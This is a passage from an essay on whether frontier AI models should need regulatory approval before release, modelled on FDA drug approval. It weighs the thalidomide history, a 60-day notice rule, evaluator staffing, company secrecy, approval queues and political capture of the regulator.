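At the same 2023 hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it.

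The FDA did not always have this power. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug after 60 days unless the agency objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept asking for better evidence, and each request restarted the 60 days. By the time the company withdrew its application, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove a drug safe and effective and wait for approval before selling it.

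AI rules in the United States and the EU are more permissive than even the 1938 law, because developers don't have to wait for a regulator. A modest first step would be to require developers to submit test results 60 days before releasing a model above a capability threshold. If the evidence was incomplete, the 60 days would start again. A determined official could then delay a dangerous launch without a general licensing system.

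The FDA also controls part of the testing. A company must normally notify it 30 days before giving a new drug to people for the first time, and the agency can block the trial. The equivalent for AI would be a right to stop internal tests or internal deployment.

The comparison with drug approval fails because a trial can't provide the same kind of evidence about a model. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, so a trial can measure whether patients with one disease do better. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes, and some will deliberately try to turn it into a weapon. A trial with well-meaning volunteers would reveal little about such misuse. The developer may also change the model every few weeks, while an ordinary FDA review of a new drug takes about ten months.

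Patents protect drugs from copies for part of the time they are on sale, so a slow review doesn't usually let a rival take the market. An AI developer could lose its lead in a few months. Drug approval also requires proof of benefit, which makes sense when a patient could take something else. The benefit that a general-purpose model would have to prove is much harder to define.

### The case against

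One practical difficulty is that an approver needs enough skilled people to keep up with the developer and find faults its own specialists missed. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of them. He still prefers six evaluators to none. A veto would make the shortage more serious, because a small team could either delay every launch or approve models it had barely checked.

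Companies also want to protect their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, and worried that evaluators might take valuable information to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

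This objection applies more strongly to publication than to a veto. A regulator could read confidential results, refuse a launch and publish only a short reason. But outsiders would have to trust the regulator, much as they now have to trust the company, and a single agency holding every developer's secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

Any veto can delay a release, but an outside approver also creates a queue. If four companies finish models in the same month, the last to be reviewed could lose sales through no fault of its own. Different approvers could also set conflicting tests. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813 and AB 1405 because it feared a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. A national law would reduce the risk of conflicting tests, but Congress has not passed one.

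Political control is a harder problem to solve with more money or staff. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the government's approval before launch protects its political interests as well as public safety. An American agency would work under different laws, but officials could still be tempted to approve a friendly company's model quickly and find faults in a critic's.

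The investor Marc Andreessen argued in 2023 that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would protect established companies from new competitors. A long and expensive approval process could have this effect even if every official were honest. Exempting models below a capability threshold would spare most small developers, but not one about to catch up with the leaders.

A government may also be unwilling to refuse anything. Jefferson Public Radio reports that President Trump has rejected calls for new rules and wants faster development to compete with China. If his administration held a second key, it might approve nearly every launch, and developers could then cite its approval as proof that their models were safe. An agency whose leaders had fixed terms and published their reasons would be harder to influence, and a company could challenge an unfair refusal in court. But someone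 would also need the right to challenge an approval, or the agency would face legal pressure only to approve releases.
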